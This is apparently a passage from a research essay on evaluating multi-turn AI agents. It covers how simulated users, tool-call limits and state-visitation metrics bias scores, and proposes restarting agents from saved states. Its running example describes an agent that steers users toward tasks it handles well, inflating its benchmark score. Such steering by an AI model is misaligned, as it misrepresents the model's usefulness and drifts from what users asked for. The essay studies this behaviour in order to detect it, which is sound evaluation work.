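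How readily a simulated user accepts suggestions can determine which agent wins, and an agreeable one could make steering look much more successful than it would be with real people. A's score of 90.5% assumes that users accept Python for 80% of unfamiliar requests. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, people took up only about 43% of the model's proposals. At that rate, A would switch about 21 of 50 unfamiliar requests to Python and score about 82%, barely ahead of B. If users accepted fewer than a third of its offers, A would fall behind.

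Researchers disagree about whether existing tests overstate or understate how badly models do. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simulated users in the snowball study were too passive, because they never objected to a model's wrong assumptions, which a real person might correct at once. On this view, the test overstates the problem. Laban and colleagues expect that it understates the problem, because their simulated users always supplied all the necessary information in the end and rarely wandered off the subject. Their manual check found that the simulation's own components made errors in fewer than 5% of conversations, which shows that the simulator mostly worked as intended but doesn't show that it behaved like a person. Only conversations with real users could settle the disagreement.

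Simulated traffic may also favor some planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, notes that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage because the other cars follow similar rules. Dauner and colleagues' results suggest that any advantage was small, since IDM scored 77 when the other cars followed those rules and 76 when they repeated their recorded movements.

The limits an evaluator sets on a run also affect the score. On the software repairs, GPT 5.1 scored 72% with a complete request but 0% with changing ones, largely because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn. Tack and colleagues had raised the limit to 200 for two other models that often reached it. One of them, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 76% in both conditions. A comparison of GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 would therefore partly reflect their different limits.

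### Combining the two kinds of test

The driving survey recommends reporting several kinds of evidence side by side, including a test on recorded data and a closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. For an agent that may be steering its own situation, evaluators could go further by using free runs to find which situations the agent enters and fixed tests to measure how well it performs in them.

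Testers would begin by giving every agent the same first requests and running each several times. They should keep the original request so that they can score both the task the agent finished and the one the user asked for. It would also help to use simulated users built on several models, and to check how often a smaller group of real people accept the agent's suggestions.

The next step is to compare the states the agents visited. Comparing their actions in a fixed set of states can mislead, as Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) explain in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*. Two agents may act almost identically but spend their time in different rooms because only one of them goes through a particular doorway. Another two may act differently only in places that neither ever reaches.

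Kanervisto and colleagues borrow a technique from software that recognizes speakers by their voices. They pool the states that all the agents visited and fit a set of overlapping clusters to them. For each agent, they then move the cluster centers toward the states that it visited, and they measure how far apart two agents' centers are:

$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}w_k\,(\mu_i^k-\mu_j^k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(\mu_i^k-\mu_j^k)$$

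Here μ_i^k is agent i's center for cluster k, w_k is the cluster's weight in the pooled data, and Σ_k describes the cluster's spread. This detects an agent that visits new kinds of states. But it could miss A's steering, because the weights are the same for every agent and two agents that visit the same clusters at very different rates can have nearly identical centers.

A simpler measure, which the same researchers use as a baseline, compares the shares of time directly:

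$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_s\big|d^{A}(s)-d^{B}(s)\big|$$

A spends 90% of its time on familiar work and B spends 50%, so D is 0.4, meaning 40% of A's time would have to move to other states to match B's. The measure becomes impractical with very many kinds of state, so evaluators of a coding agent might use a short list of labels, such as the programming language, the type of task and whether the request is still the original one. Repeated runs of a single agent would show how large D gets by chance.

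A difference in visited states doesn't show that either agent gained from it. To find out, evaluators can save states from each agent's runs and *restart* both agents from all of them. For a coding agent, this means copying the repository and the conversation up to that point. In the example, the results would be:

| Starting states | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| States from A's runs | 90.5% | 80% |
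| States from B's runs | 72.5% | 80% |

A scores 7.5 points lower than B in B's states, but 18 points higher in its own states than in B's, which gives it a 10.5-point lead in the free runs. B does no better in A's states than in its own, so A's states are favorable to A specifically rather than easier for every agent.

Evaluators should add restarts from rare or dangerous states that neither agent reached. They should also repeat some restarts unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance. For part of this work, they can use the materials that Laban and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have published for splitting tasks over several turns, and the code that Li and colleagues have published for replaying a conversation with one reply changed.

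Those replays keep the user's later messages unchanged, which seriously limits their use for studying steering. If evaluators remove A's offer to use Python, the user's next recorded message may still be "Python is fine". They would need a simulated user to continue from that point, and its habits would again affect the result. Restarting the same conversation with several simulated users would at least show how much the result depends on which one is used.
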